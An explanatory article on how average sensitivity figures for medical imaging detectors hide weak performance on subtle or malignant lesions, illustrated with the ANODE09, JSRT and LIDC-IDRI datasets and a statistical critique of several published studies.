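# Sensitivity by lesion subtlety and malignancy: whether average accuracy hides the failures of medical imaging AI

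## What an average sensitivity is made of

Hospitals and screening programmes use software to help find small abnormalities in medical images, such as spots in the lung on a CT scan, cancers on a mammogram, or polyps in colonoscopy video. The software, called a detector, marks suspected lesions, and in most settings a doctor then checks the marks. The most studied target is the lung nodule, a roughly round spot up to 30 mm across that may or may not be cancer.

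Developers and journals usually describe a detector by one figure, such as "90% of nodules found". That figure is an average over lesions that range from bright, isolated balls to faint smudges behind a rib. Some researchers therefore also report results for separate groups of lesions, called strata, sorted by how hard the lesions are to see or how likely they are to be cancer.

### Marks, hits and false positives

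A test needs a set of scans and a reference standard, the list of lesions that the testers treat as real. Experienced readers usually draw up the list. The detector processes the same scans and returns marks, each with a position and a score. A higher score means the detector rates a lesion there as more likely.

A rule then decides which marks are close enough to count. *Comparing and combining algorithms for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules* (van Ginneken, Armato and colleagues, 2009) describes ANODE09, which compared six nodule detectors on 50 lung screening scans and counted a mark as a hit if it lay within 1.5 times the nodule's radius. *Tri-Reader* (2026), which describes a recent nodule-finding system, uses a stricter limit of half the nodule's diameter, up to a maximum of 5 mm. A listed lesion without a hit is a miss, and a mark that hits nothing is a false positive.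 ANODE09 made an exception for 433 "irrelevant" findings, such as scars and calcified nodules, and ignored marks on them.

Sensitivity is the number of hits divided by the number of lesions on the list, so it depends as much on the list as on the software. In an extreme case from *MIRTO* (2026), an evaluation protocol for software that outlines abnormalities in brain MRI, the list ranged from 440 to 5,473 entries across four definitions of a lesion, while the rule for joining neighbouring points into one lesion changed the number of hits by at most one.

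Whoever runs the detector sets a threshold, a score below which the software drops its marks. A low threshold yields more hits and more false positives. The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the average number of false positives per scan as the threshold moves. Van Ginneken and colleagues summarised the curve as the mean sensitivity at seven false-positive rates, which start at one for every eight scans and double each time until they reach eight per scan. Most products in clinical use at the time ran at between 1 and 4 false positives per scan. The organisers added the lower rates to make the task harder, and because software that works without a doctor would need to raise very few false alarms. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso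 and colleagues, 2016) kept the same seven rates for LUNA16, a larger benchmark, and called the average the Competition Performance Metric (CPM). The best single system in ANODE09 had sensitivities of 0.450, 0.488, 0.570, 0.638, 0.712, 0.768 and 0.797 at the seven rates, so its CPM was 0.632. A hospital would not observe this average, because it runs its detector at one threshold.

Another common summary, the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, usually describes whole scans or patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A nodule detector's score for a scan is typically that of its highest-scoring mark, which can make the software look better than it is. *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems* (Park, 2024) gives the example of a scan with four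 nodules on which a detector finds two and also makes two false marks, one of which has the top score of 0.90. The scan ranks high among the diseased cases because of a false mark, and the two missed nodules do not affect the AUC.

### The weighted mean

Suppose the lesions on the reference list fall into groups. Let w₁ be the share of lesions in group 1 and S₁ the detector's sensitivity in that group, and so on for the others. Adding up the hits group by group and dividing by the total number of lesions gives the overall sensitivity:

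S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + …

In an invented example, a test set holds 1,000 lesions, of which 900 are obvious and 100 subtle. A detector finds 95% of the obvious ones (855) and 40% of the subtle ones (40), so its overall sensitivity is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. If half the lesions were subtle, the same detector at the same threshold would have a sensitivity of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%.

Someone who knows only that the average sensitivity was 89.5% and that a tenth of the lesions were subtle can conclude nothing about sensitivity on the subtle ones. A detector that found 895 of 900 obvious lesions and none of 100 subtle ones would score 89.5%, and so would one that found all the subtle lesions and 795 of the obvious ones. The average constrains a group's sensitivity more as the group's share of the lesions grows. If the average is S and the group's share is w, the group's sensitivity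 must be at least (S − (1 − w)) / w, or zero if that is negative. With an average of 89.5%, this minimum is zero if a tenth of the lesions are subtle and 79% if half are.

Improvement on a small group also has little effect on the average. If the invented detector's sensitivity to subtle lesions rose from 40% to 60%, its average sensitivity would rise only from 89.5% to 91.5%. In *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) found the same effect in software that finds people, animals and vehicles in photographs. Complete success with partly hidden objects would have raised the software's summary score by only a few percent.

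ANODE09 supplies real numbers. Its organisers split the nodules at 5 mm, and the published fractions correspond to 117 small nodules and 90 large ones. System F, a commercial product from Philips, had a CPM of 0.155 on small nodules and 0.329 on large ones; the weighted mean is 0.231. System B, from the University of Bari, had 0.339 and 0.227, with a mean of 0.291. So B ranks above F overall, yet F is clearly better on the larger nodules, which are the ones more likely to be cancer. By the formula, F would have overtaken B on any set in which large nodules made up more than about 64% of the total. (F's figures are rough, because the product did not disclose its scores and the organisers had to reconstruct them from the order of its marks.)

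The best system, E, scored about the same on small nodules (0.634) as on large ones (0.628), but its score varied with location. It scored 0.766 on nodules touching a fissure, one of the thin membranes between the lobes of the lung, and 0.435 on those touching the lung's outer lining. An average can therefore be a fair summary across nodule sizes and still hide differences between locations.

Splitting lesions by subtlety leaves fewer in each group, so the sensitivity estimates are less precise. In the invented example, the AI detects 855 of 900 obvious lesions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93–96% for sensitivity. It detects 40 of 100 subtle lesions, for an interval of 31–50%. If there were only ten subtle lesions and it detected four, the interval would be 17–69%, too wide to tell a serious weakness from a mild one.

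### Hard to see is not the same as dangerous

Readers can rate a lesion's subtlety and its malignancy separately. Subtlety is how hard the lesion is to see, commonly rated from 1 for the hardest to 5 for obvious. Malignancy, also rated from 1 to 5, is the reader's opinion from the image of how likely the lesion is to be cancer, not a tissue diagnosis. The radiologists who annotated LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans, gave both ratings. The two are easy to confuse, partly because larger nodules tend to be both easier to see and more likely to be malignant. But subtle and obvious lesions can each be benign or malignant.

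| | Unlikely to be cancer | Likely to be cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Obvious** | A calcified nodule, so dense that it shows up bright white | A solid 20 mm nodule with a spiky edge, in otherwise clear lung |
| **Subtle** | A 3 mm nodule, probably a lymph node or the remnant of an old infection | A hazy nodule barely denser than the lung around it |

Missing the calcified nodule does the patient almost no harm, since a radiologist would dismiss it anyway. Missing the 3 mm nodule rarely does more harm, because almost all very small nodules are benign, as van Ginneken and colleagues point out. Marking the 3 mm nodule can even be harmful if it leads to repeat scans for a spot that would never have grown.

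Missing the spiky 20 mm nodule, by contrast, could kill the patient, but how often that happens depends on who else reads the scan. A radiologist will usually see the nodule, so the danger is greatest where the software is used alone or where the doctor has come to rely on it.

A second reader is much less likely to catch a hazy (subsolid) nodule that software misses, because the same features often make it hard for people to see. Setio and colleagues note that subsolid nodules are less common than solid ones but more likely to be cancerous. A good detector could help most with these nodules, and a miss is most likely to go uncorrected.

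The seriousness of low sensitivity on subtle lesions therefore depends on what the missed lesions were. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Commercial Software for Detecting Ischemic Lesions on DWI* studied stroke patients scanned with a type of MRI. The software found 385 of 461 lesions (83.5%), but it found at least one lesion in 224 of 235 patients (95.3%). The lesions it missed were smaller, and none of the misses changed whether a patient could have emergency treatment to restore blood flow. Even so, tiny lesions can matter for preventing the next stroke.

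### One threshold for every stratum

Sensitivity can be split by subtlety because every lesion on the reference list can carry a rating, but false positives have no lesion to rate. In ANODE09, the most common false positives were forks in blood vessels. A detector therefore has one false-positive rate on a given set of scans, which its threshold fixes, and all the strata share it. A report can say, for example, that a detector finds 95% of obvious lesions and 40% of subtle ones at one false positive per scan, but it can't give a separate false-positive rate for subtle lesions.

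Careful studies follow this logic. *Anatomy-Decomposed Chest Computed Tomography (CT) Projections as Scalable Supervision for Bone Suppression* (2026) sets one threshold per model, at two false positives per image, and applies it to both lesion groups it compares. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) graded suspected cancers on a four-point visibility scale. They found that the detection rates of three AI models fell with visibility, most sharply between "subtle" and "very subtle". They separately measured a single false-positive rate for each model on 5,784 normal radiographs, and these rates were between 0.065 and 0.147 per examination.

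Lowering the shared threshold to find more of the subtle lesions also adds false positives. In ANODE09, System E found 47.5% of the nodules on the lung's outer lining at an average of one false positive per scan and 72.9% at an average of eight. Those averages include scans without such nodules.

Precision, the share of marks that are correct, is a poor way to compare strata because it depends on how many lesions each stratum contains. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the lesions in each of two groups, and its 100 false positives count against both. If one group has 900 lesions, precision is 720 out of 820, or 88%. If the other has 100, it is 80 out of 180, or 44%, though the detector is equally good at both. Hoiem and colleagues corrected for this by using the same fixed number of objects in the formula for every group.

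Unlike lesion traits, traits of the whole image also occur in healthy mammograms, so researchers can count false positives separately for, say, dense and fatty breasts. *T-SYNTH* (2025), a collection of synthetic breast images, includes FROC curves for both kinds of trait. Detection was better in less dense breasts and for larger or denser lesions.

### The spectrum of patients

This problem is much older than AI detectors. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test can seem more accurate than it is if the study evaluating it includes too narrow a range of patients, sick or healthy. They blamed this, along with a failure to determine the test result and the true diagnosis independently, for the early enthusiasm and later disappointment over two blood tests, one for cancer and one for bacterial infection.

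Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and that an imperfect test is wrong most often near the dividing line. A study of advanced cases has few patients near that line. They give the example of researchers evaluating a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic, where nearly every woman is either plainly pregnant or plainly not. The phenomenon used to be called spectrum bias, but they prefer "spectrum effect" because the differences in performance between groups of patients are real.

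Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, measured the sensitivity of the cervical smear test in 1,781 women. The smear detected 70% of the women with disease among those who came for routine screening, and 93% among those referred because of an earlier abnormal smear. The screening group included 70 women with disease and the referred group 285, so the weighted average is about 88%, close to the figure for referred women even though three quarters of the women in the study came for screening. Part of the gap arose because the people reading the slides knew the women's histories. When pathologists reread the slides without that information, the sensitivities were 75% for the screening group and 89% for the referred group.

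A narrow spectrum of cases can also lower results. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tests AI models on 50 deliberately difficult cases and acknowledges that this choice introduces spectrum bias, so a low score on it does not estimate performance in routine practice.

For detectors, much of this selection happens through the reference standard, often unnoticed. Yoshida and colleagues counted only lesions that the second, expert reader had accepted, so a cancer too faint for that reader to see could not count as a miss. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* cites an earlier experiment in which Kim and colleagues tested one algorithm on one set of chest radiographs against two reference standards. Its sensitivity was 69.6% when readers had marked the lesions with the help of CT, including some barely visible on the radiograph, and 82.7% when readers had marked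 them from the radiographs alone.

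## Chest radiographs: the JSRT nodules and their five grades of subtlety

A chest radiograph, the ordinary chest X-ray, flattens the depth of the chest into one picture, so a rib, a blood vessel or the heart can hide a nodule. In 2000 the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology (JSRT) released a public set of radiographs in which every nodule has a subtlety rating, and researchers have tested detectors on it ever since. Breaking down the results by subtlety can be revealing, but the set has only 154 nodules, so each group is small.

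### The database and its grades

Shiraishi, Katsuragawa and colleagues (2000) described the set in *Development of a digital image database for chest radiographs*. They collected 247 film radiographs from 14 medical centres and scanned them at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, with a pixel size of 0.175 mm. Of these, 154 show a single nodule and 93 show none. *The detection of lung cancer using massive artificial neural network* lists the nodules by grade: 25 extremely subtle (grade 1), 29 very subtle (2), 50 subtle (3), 38 relatively obvious (4) and 12 obvious (5). It also counts 100 malignant and 54 benign nodules. These labels are based on diagnoses rather than readers' opinions of the image, though a few are tentative, such as "suspected lung metastasis".

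Shiraishi and colleagues also asked 20 radiologists to read the radiographs. The readers' AUC ranged from 0.574 to 0.991 across the five grades; guessing would give 0.5.

Later papers disagree about where the grades came from. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (Alexander, Waite and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the consensus of a panel of radiologists. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022) and a conference poster by Maruyama, Muramatsu and Shimosegawa attribute them to the performance of the 20 readers. The original paper's summary favours the first account, because it says Shiraishi and colleagues classified the images by how subtle the nodules looked and then used the reading experiment to characterise the five groups.

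The order matters because if the organisers had sorted the nodules by how many of the 20 readers missed them, those readers would do badly on grade 1 by construction. Any new reader or detector would tend to look better than they did on those nodules. A consensus grade avoids this circularity, but it is still an opinion, and radiologists often rate the same nodule differently.

### One average, different nodules

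*Full-resolution Lung Nodule Segmentation from Chest X-ray Images* (Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) breaks down a detector's results by these grades. The detector's encoder-decoder network condenses an image into a compact set of features, then expands them into a map the size of the original image, in which each pixel has a score for belonging to a nodule. A second program fits an ellipse around each bright blob on the map and discards blobs that are too small, stretched or faint. Each remaining blob is a mark.

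They divided 140 nodule radiographs into ten groups, trained a network on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every radiograph had been tested once. Each network therefore learned from only about 126 images. They tried networks with five, six and seven layers, at three image resolutions and with four ways of preparing the images. The best of these 36 combinations found 119 of the 140 nodules (85.0%) at 7.9 false positives per image. That sensitivity is probably slightly too high, because they chose the best combination using the same 140 images.

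The researchers noticed that the networks detected some subtle nodules early in training but missed them later. One extremely subtle nodule appeared after 11 passes through the training images, along with several false positives, but was gone after the twelfth. An obvious nodule was clearest after the twelfth. They therefore combined the maps from three consecutive passes, keeping the highest score at each pixel.

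These results come from an earlier generation of detectors. The three recent AI models that Yoshida and colleagues tested all made fewer than 0.15 false positives per normal radiograph, while Horry's best network made more than 50 times as many. When Horry and colleagues filtered out more marks to reduce false positives to three per image, overall sensitivity fell to about 60%. An older method, described by Chen, Suzuki and MacMahon (2011) in *Development and evaluation of a computer aided diagnostic scheme*, did about as well as the networks, finding 110 of the same 140 nodules at 5.0 false positives per image.

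The scoring rule was also lenient. A mark counted as a hit if its centre lay within 128 pixels, or 22.4 mm, of the nodule's centre. If the lungs fill about a third of the picture, at least one of seven marks placed at random inside them would land that close to the nodule in roughly one image in five. Some of the hits on the faintest nodules may therefore be due to chance.

The table below gives the number of nodules that the best network at each resolution found, alongside the sensitivity of the original 20 radiologists, which Horry and colleagues took from the JSRT data.

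| Grade | Radiologists | 512 × 512 pixels | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 2,048 × 2,048 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, obvious | 99.6% | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| 4, relatively obvious | 92.6% | 35 of 38 (92%) | 35 of 38 (92%) | 31 of 38 (82%) |
| 3, subtle | 75.7% | 40 of 48 (83%) | 42 of 48 (88%) | 44 of 48 (92%) |
| 2, very subtle | 54.7% | 18 of 23 (78%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
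| 1, extremely subtle | 29.6% | 9 of 19 (47%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| All | 70.3% | 114 of 140 (81%) | 117 of 140 (84%) | 114 of 140 (81%) |

The network had the same average sensitivity at the lowest and highest resolutions, finding 114 of 140 nodules at each, but the results differed by subtlety. At 512 pixels it found 47 of the 50 nodules in the two obvious grades and 67 of the 90 in the three subtle grades. At full resolution it found 42 of the obvious nodules and 72 of the subtle ones.

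Horry and colleagues conclude that shrinking the image weakens the signal from subtle nodules but smooths the background, which helps with obvious ones. They prefer full resolution because a radiologist will see the obvious nodules anyway, though that reasoning fails if the software works alone.

The evidence for the resolution effect is weaker than the conclusion implies. The gain is mainly in grade 3, where the number of nodules found rises from 40 to 42 to 44. In grades 1 and 2 together, the networks found 27, 28 and 28 of 42 nodules, which is almost no change. The number of layers also varied with resolution, because the totals match the five-layer network at 512 pixels, the six-layer one at 1,024 and the seven-layer one at 2,048. The full-resolution column therefore does not come from the 85% network that Horry and colleagues report as their main result.

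### Comparing the network with the radiologists

The network's sensitivity is higher than the radiologists' on every subtle grade (58% against 30% on grade 1 at full resolution), but the figures are not directly comparable because the two were not tested on the same nodules. Horry and colleagues followed earlier studies in leaving out 14 nodules outside the visible lung field, because their method blacks out everything beyond it. The radiologists' percentages correspond to whole numbers of hits only if all 154 nodules counted. On grade 1, for example, 29.6% is 148 hits in 500 readings, or 25 nodules read by 20 people.

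Comparing the counts by grade shows that six of the 14 omitted nodules were extremely subtle (grade 1), six were very subtle and two were subtle. Nine of the 14 were malignant. Radiologists reading for the JSRT had to look for these nodules. If they count as misses, the full-resolution network's sensitivity drops from 81% to 74% overall (114 of 154), and from 58% to 44% on grade 1 (11 of 25). Its grade 1 sensitivity would still be higher than the radiologists', but with 6.6 false positives per image, which Horry and colleagues do not compare with any false-positive rate for the radiologists.

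They also report that the network's results varied more than the radiologists', with standard deviations of up to about 50 percentage points, and attribute this to some of the ten test groups being harder than others. The arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation, that the two standard deviations measure different things. On the obvious nodules, the radiologists' standard deviation of 1.86 is what results when one of 20 readers misses one of 12 nodules, so it measures differences between readers. The network's 28.87 is the standard deviation of 11 scores of 100% and one of 0%. It comes from scoring each nodule as found or missed, so it cannot be compared with the spread between readers.

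### Subtle cancers and subtle benign nodules

Horry and colleagues then split each grade into malignant and benign nodules for the seven-layer network at full resolution. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. The brackets show 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which are designed to stay accurate when counts are small.

| Grade | Malignant nodules found | Benign nodules found |
|---|---|---|
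| 5, obvious | 7 of 7 (65–100%) | 4 of 5 (38–96%) |
| 4, relatively obvious | 24 of 28 (69–94%) | 7 of 10 (40–89%) |
| 3, subtle | 30 of 33 (76–97%) | 14 of 15 (70–99%) |
| 2, very subtle | 10 of 13 (50–92%) | 7 of 10 (40–89%) |
| 1, extremely subtle | 4 of 10 (17–69%) | 7 of 9 (45–94%) |
| All | 75 of 91 (73–89%) | 39 of 49 (66–89%) |

The network found 82.4% of malignant nodules and 79.6% of benign ones overall, but among extremely subtle nodules it found 40% of the malignant ones and 78% of the benign ones. Horry and colleagues call this a very important limitation, because extremely subtle cancers are the ones doctors would most like to catch early. They suggest that benign nodules stand out better on an X-ray because they contain more calcium.

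The explanation is plausible, but the gap rests on very few nodules. With n nodules, a found share p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 4 out of 10 this gives 0.428 ± 0.260, or 17% to 69%. For 7 out of 9 it gives 0.695 ± 0.242, or 45% to 94%. The ranges overlap from 45% to 69%, so both groups could have the same true sensitivity. Finding one more cancer would have raised the observed sensitivity for malignant nodules by ten percentage points.

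Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide to whether two groups differ. Fisher's exact test is more direct. Suppose that malignancy makes no difference and that the network finds 11 of these 19 nodules. Then all 75,582 ways of choosing the 11 are equally likely. In 12,834 of them, the split between malignant and benign is at least as improbable as the one observed. The p-value is therefore 12,834 / 75,582, or about 0.17, which means that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six.

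The grade 1 gap is also the largest against malignant nodules among the five grades, so readers are likely to notice it first. The network did better on malignant nodules in grades 5, 4 and 2, and nearly equally well on malignant and benign nodules in grade 3. With five comparisons, one at p = 0.17 is unremarkable.

A p-value of 0.17 does not show that the network is equally sensitive to the two kinds of nodule, either. If the true sensitivities were 40% and 78%, a study would need roughly 25 to 30 nodules of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Horry and colleagues had ten of one kind and nine of the other, so they would probably have missed a real gap of that size.

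The same ten cancers do support a different conclusion, that the network was worse at extremely subtle cancers than its average suggests. It found 4 of the 10, compared with 71 of the 81 other cancers (Fisher's test, p of about 0.002). The interval for the ten, 17% to 69%, lies entirely below the overall sensitivity of 81%. It is still unclear whether the network was worse at these cancers than at equally faint benign nodules.

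Because each radiograph holds one nodule, Horry and colleagues could also group false positives by the grade of the nodule in the same image. The rates range from 4.6 to 8.8 false positives per image with no steady trend, although the paper describes them as increasing with subtlety. For malignant nodules, the rates from obvious to extremely subtle are 5.9, 6.8, 6.8, 5.7 and 7.5.

### Software as a second reader

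Ohlmann-Knafo, Ramanauskas and colleagues (2022), in *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays*, used the same database to study how software and doctors work together. Four radiologists and four radiology residents from one German and one Lithuanian institution read all 247 radiographs and recorded whether each showed a nodule. ChestEye Quality, a commercial product from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, then compared its own analysis with the reader's answer and flagged radiographs where the reader might have missed something. Every flag went back to the reader in "automated" mode, while in "assisted" mode a remote radiologist first removed the flags that looked wrong.

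The table gives the average sensitivity by grade. The last row is the share of nodule-free radiographs wrongly called positive, which is 100% minus the specificity.

| | Readers alone | With software, automated | With software, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5, obvious | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grade 4 | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Grade 3 | 73% | 85% | 83% |
| Grade 2 | 44% | 76% | 70% |
| Grade 1, extremely subtle | 17% | 39% | 36% |
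| All nodules | 66% | 80% | 78% |
| False alarms on nodule-free radiographs | 24% | 34% | 27% |

These eight readers did not take part in the original JSRT experiment, yet their sensitivity falls at every step from grade 5 to grade 1. So the grades predict difficulty for people other than those who assigned them.

The overall gain of 14 points was spread unevenly across the grades. Weighting each grade's gain by its number of nodules gives about 22 extra nodules per reader. About 15 of these come from grades 1 and 2, which hold just over a third of the nodules. The software did not help with obvious nodules, and the average understates its benefit to a hospital whose problem is faint ones.

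On grade 1, the hardest, readers without the automated software reported a nodule in 17% of the radiographs that had one and 24% of those that didn't. Their answers were no better than guesses, in line with the AUC of 0.574, the lowest in the original experiment. With the software, the rates rose to 39% and 34%, so a positive answer was still only weak evidence of an extremely subtle nodule. The software helped more clearly on grade 2, where sensitivity rose from 44% to 76%, far more than the ten-point rise in false alarms.

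The software also had trouble where the readers did. It flagged about 57% of the grade 2 nodules that the readers had missed, but only about 27% of the grade 1 nodules they had missed.

The 22 extra nodules also depend on a large assumption. Ohlmann-Knafo and colleagues treated every missed nodule as a failure to notice, and so counted it as found once the software had flagged the radiograph. They did not test whether the readers would change their minds. A reader who had noticed the shadow and dismissed it as a blood vessel might well dismiss it again. The researchers cite estimates that failures to notice make up 60–90% of radiological errors. If readers accepted only 60% of the correct flags, grade 1 sensitivity would rise to about 30% instead of 39%, and grade 2 to about 63% instead of 76%. The calculation also seems to assume that readers would accept every wrong flag, in which case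 the loss of specificity is a worst case.

How much that loss matters depends on how rare nodules are. In the JSRT set, 62% of the radiographs contain one. Ohlmann-Knafo and colleagues put the figure in general practice at around 0.1–0.2%, so 20 of 10,000 ordinary radiographs might show a nodule. If the JSRT results carried over, the automated mode would add about three true findings and about 1,000 false alarms. The assisted mode would add two or three true findings and about 300 false alarms, but it would also take a second radiologist's time. Ordinary radiographs also contain many other abnormalities that could trigger a flag, so the real number of false alarms could be higher.

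Six of the paper's 12 authors were affiliated with Oxipit, which makes the product. Their affiliation does not make the figures wrong, and the paper states its assumptions openly. But assuming that readers accept every correct flag favours the product. A trial that recorded the readers' final decisions would not need that assumption.

### Trying to repair the weak grades

One response to poor results on subtle nodules is to leave the subtlest ones out of the training data, as Horry and colleagues did. They suspected that these nodules gave the network little to learn from, because the marked area was often close to a pinpoint and readers disagreed about them. They trained one set of networks on all 140 nodules, another on the 121 left after removing grade 1, a third on the 98 left after removing grades 1 and 2, and a fourth on the 50 in grades 4 and 5. They tested all of them on 60 nodule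 radiographs from ChestX-ray14, a separate collection from the US National Institutes of Health.

The best single result came from training without grades 1 and 2. The five-layer network at full resolution found 85.0% of the outside nodules, against 78.3% with all 140 in training, though false positives rose from 15.0 to 16.4 per image. Horry and colleagues take this as confirmation that the subtlest nodules harm training. Across all nine pairings of depth and resolution, however, sensitivity rose in five and fell in four without the two grades, while false positives fell in five and rose in four. The changes in sensitivity ranged from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 20, and most amounted to a few nodules, since each nodule accounts for 1.7 points.

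Horry and colleagues had no subtlety grades for the ChestX-ray14 nodules, so their outside test could not measure sensitivity to faint and plain nodules separately. A network trained without faint nodules might have detected more of the plain ones and fewer of the faint ones, and its overall sensitivity would still have gone up.

The opposite approach is to add synthetic subtle nodules to the detector's training data, since real ones are scarce. Goyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) at Qure.ai, an Indian medical imaging software company, did this in *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection*. They trained a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing random noise step by step, on about two million patches of chest radiographs. They then taught it to add a nodule at a chosen spot on a real radiograph.

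To control visibility, the researchers added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which changes the main model's output by an adjustable amount. They trained it on 5,000 nodules that radiologists had graded from 1 to 5, and set its strength to 2^(2+s) for grade s, which gives 8 for an extremely subtle nodule and 128 for an obvious one. Three radiologists then ranked sets of three synthetic nodules by visibility. Their majority order matched the intended one in 8 of 10 sets (Wilson interval 49% to 94%), while guessing would succeed about one time in six. The adapter therefore does control visibility, though how reliably is uncertain.

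Adding synthetic nodules to the training data improved detection modestly. Goyal and colleagues trained a detector on about 10,000 real nodules and nearly 100,000 normal radiographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.856 on the JSRT set. Adding 10,000 synthetic nodules of all kinds raised this to 0.902. Older methods of making synthetic nodules gave about 0.88, so roughly half of the gain came from having extra examples of any sort. The JSRT set has only 247 radiographs, so the AUC of 0.856 is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, although testing both detectors on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

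That AUC mixes all five grades, so Goyal and colleagues also tested subtle nodules directly. They generated faint nodules with the dial set below 24, which falls between grades 2 and 3, and trained on 10,000 real and 12,000 synthetic nodules. Sensitivity on the JSRT's extremely subtle nodules rose by 12%, which is three more nodules out of 25 if they mean percentage points. They measured sensitivity at the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which can differ between detectors, and they don't report the false-positive rate. Some of the gain could therefore come from a lower threshold rather than better detection of faint nodules.

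## LIDC-IDRI: how four radiologists rated nodules on CT

LIDC-IDRI, the public collection of chest CT scans, is much larger than the JSRT set, which gives each of its 154 nodules a single grade. It keeps up to four radiologists' ratings of each nodule, so researchers can see where the experts disagreed. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes the finished collection of 1,018 scans from 1,010 patients. Five American medical centres began the work in 2001 with backing from the US National Cancer Institute, and two more centres and eight imaging companies joined in 2004.

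### Two readings of every scan

The centres used scans they had already made for diagnosis or lung screening. A radiologist at each centre briefly reviewed the candidates and chose scans with no more than about six nodules between 3 and 30 mm. Twelve radiologists from five of the centres then read the chosen scans, with four radiologists from different centres reading each one.

In the first, blinded phase, each radiologist worked alone and sorted lesions into three categories: nodules of 3 to 30 mm, nodules under 3 mm that were not clearly benign, and other abnormalities of at least 3 mm, such as scars. The radiologist outlined each larger nodule on every slice where it appeared, and marked the centre of lesions in the other two categories with a single point. The consortium deliberately did not define "nodule" because it doubted that words could capture the idea, so each radiologist applied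 a personal standard.

In the unblinded reading, each radiologist received all four sets of marks, without the other readers' names, and went through the scan again alone, with no meeting or vote. The radiologist had to inspect every nodule mark and could keep, delete or recategorise their own marks or add new ones. After this review, each radiologist rated the lesions they classified as nodules of 3 mm or more. Each rated lesion therefore has one to four sets of ratings, one from each reader who classified it that way.

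Armato and colleagues stress that the four final opinions are not independent. If only one radiologist's mark remains on a lesion, the other three probably looked at it and decided it was not a nodule. A lesion that all four missed in the blinded reading would probably never have entered the list.

One of the investigators then checked the marks for unintentional errors, such as stray clicks or two categories for one lesion, but did not look for inconsistent ratings. The check raised queries on 449 of the 1,018 scans, and the radiologist had meant to place the mark in only 25 of those.

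### The scales

pylidc's *Annotation*, the documentation of a software library that researchers use to read the files, gives the wording of the two scales that matter most here:

| Rating | Subtlety | Malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extremely subtle | Highly unlikely |
| 2 | Moderately subtle | Moderately unlikely |
| 3 | Fairly subtle | Indeterminate |
| 4 | Moderately obvious | Moderately suspicious |
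| 5 | Obvious | Highly suspicious |

The radiologists also rated seven other features:

- internal structure: soft tissue, fluid, fat or air
- calcification: five patterns, or none
- sphericity: from linear to round
- margin: from poorly defined to sharp
- lobulation: how far the outline bulges
- spiculation: how far spikes stick out from the edge
- texture: from hazy to solid

The consortium's guide to the files, LIDC (2006), describes subtlety as difficulty of detection. *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* adds that subtlety refers to the contrast between the nodule and its surroundings. These definitions differ slightly, because a bright nodule among blood vessels of the same brightness contrasts strongly with the lung but is easy to overlook.

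The radiologists rated malignancy without any information about the patient, and the consortium told them to assume a 60-year-old male smoker. The 30 patients in the consortium's pilot study included 12 women and ranged in age from 22 to 84. A malignancy rating of 4 is therefore a judgement of how the nodule looks, and it would probably overstate the risk for a young person who had never smoked.

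The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), which distributes the collection, warns that the centres rated spiculation and lobulation inconsistently in about 100 of the first 399 scans. Early documentation also described both scales in reverse. The warning does not cover the subtlety or malignancy ratings.

Most of the nodules are easy to see. *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks* reports 3,091 ratings for each feature. For subtlety, 1,519 (49%) are 5, "obvious", and only 303 (10%) are 1 or 2. With so few subtle nodules, a detector's average sensitivity is a poor measure of how well it finds them.

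### How far the readers agreed

Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, 928 (35%) were marked as such by all four and 777 (29%) by only one.

The pilot study shows how much the second reading changed the results. Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, analysed both phases for the first 30 scans. Five chest radiologists with at least 15 years' experience each read the 24 scans from centres other than their own. The table shows how many readers called each lesion a nodule of 3 mm or more.

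| Readers in agreement | Pilot, blinded | Pilot, unblinded | Full collection, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 24 (34%) | 27 (46%) | 928 (35%) |
| Two or three | 18 (25%) | 15 (25%) | 964 (36%) |
| One | 29 (41%) | 17 (29%) | 777 (29%) |
| Total lesions | 71 | 59 | 2,669 |

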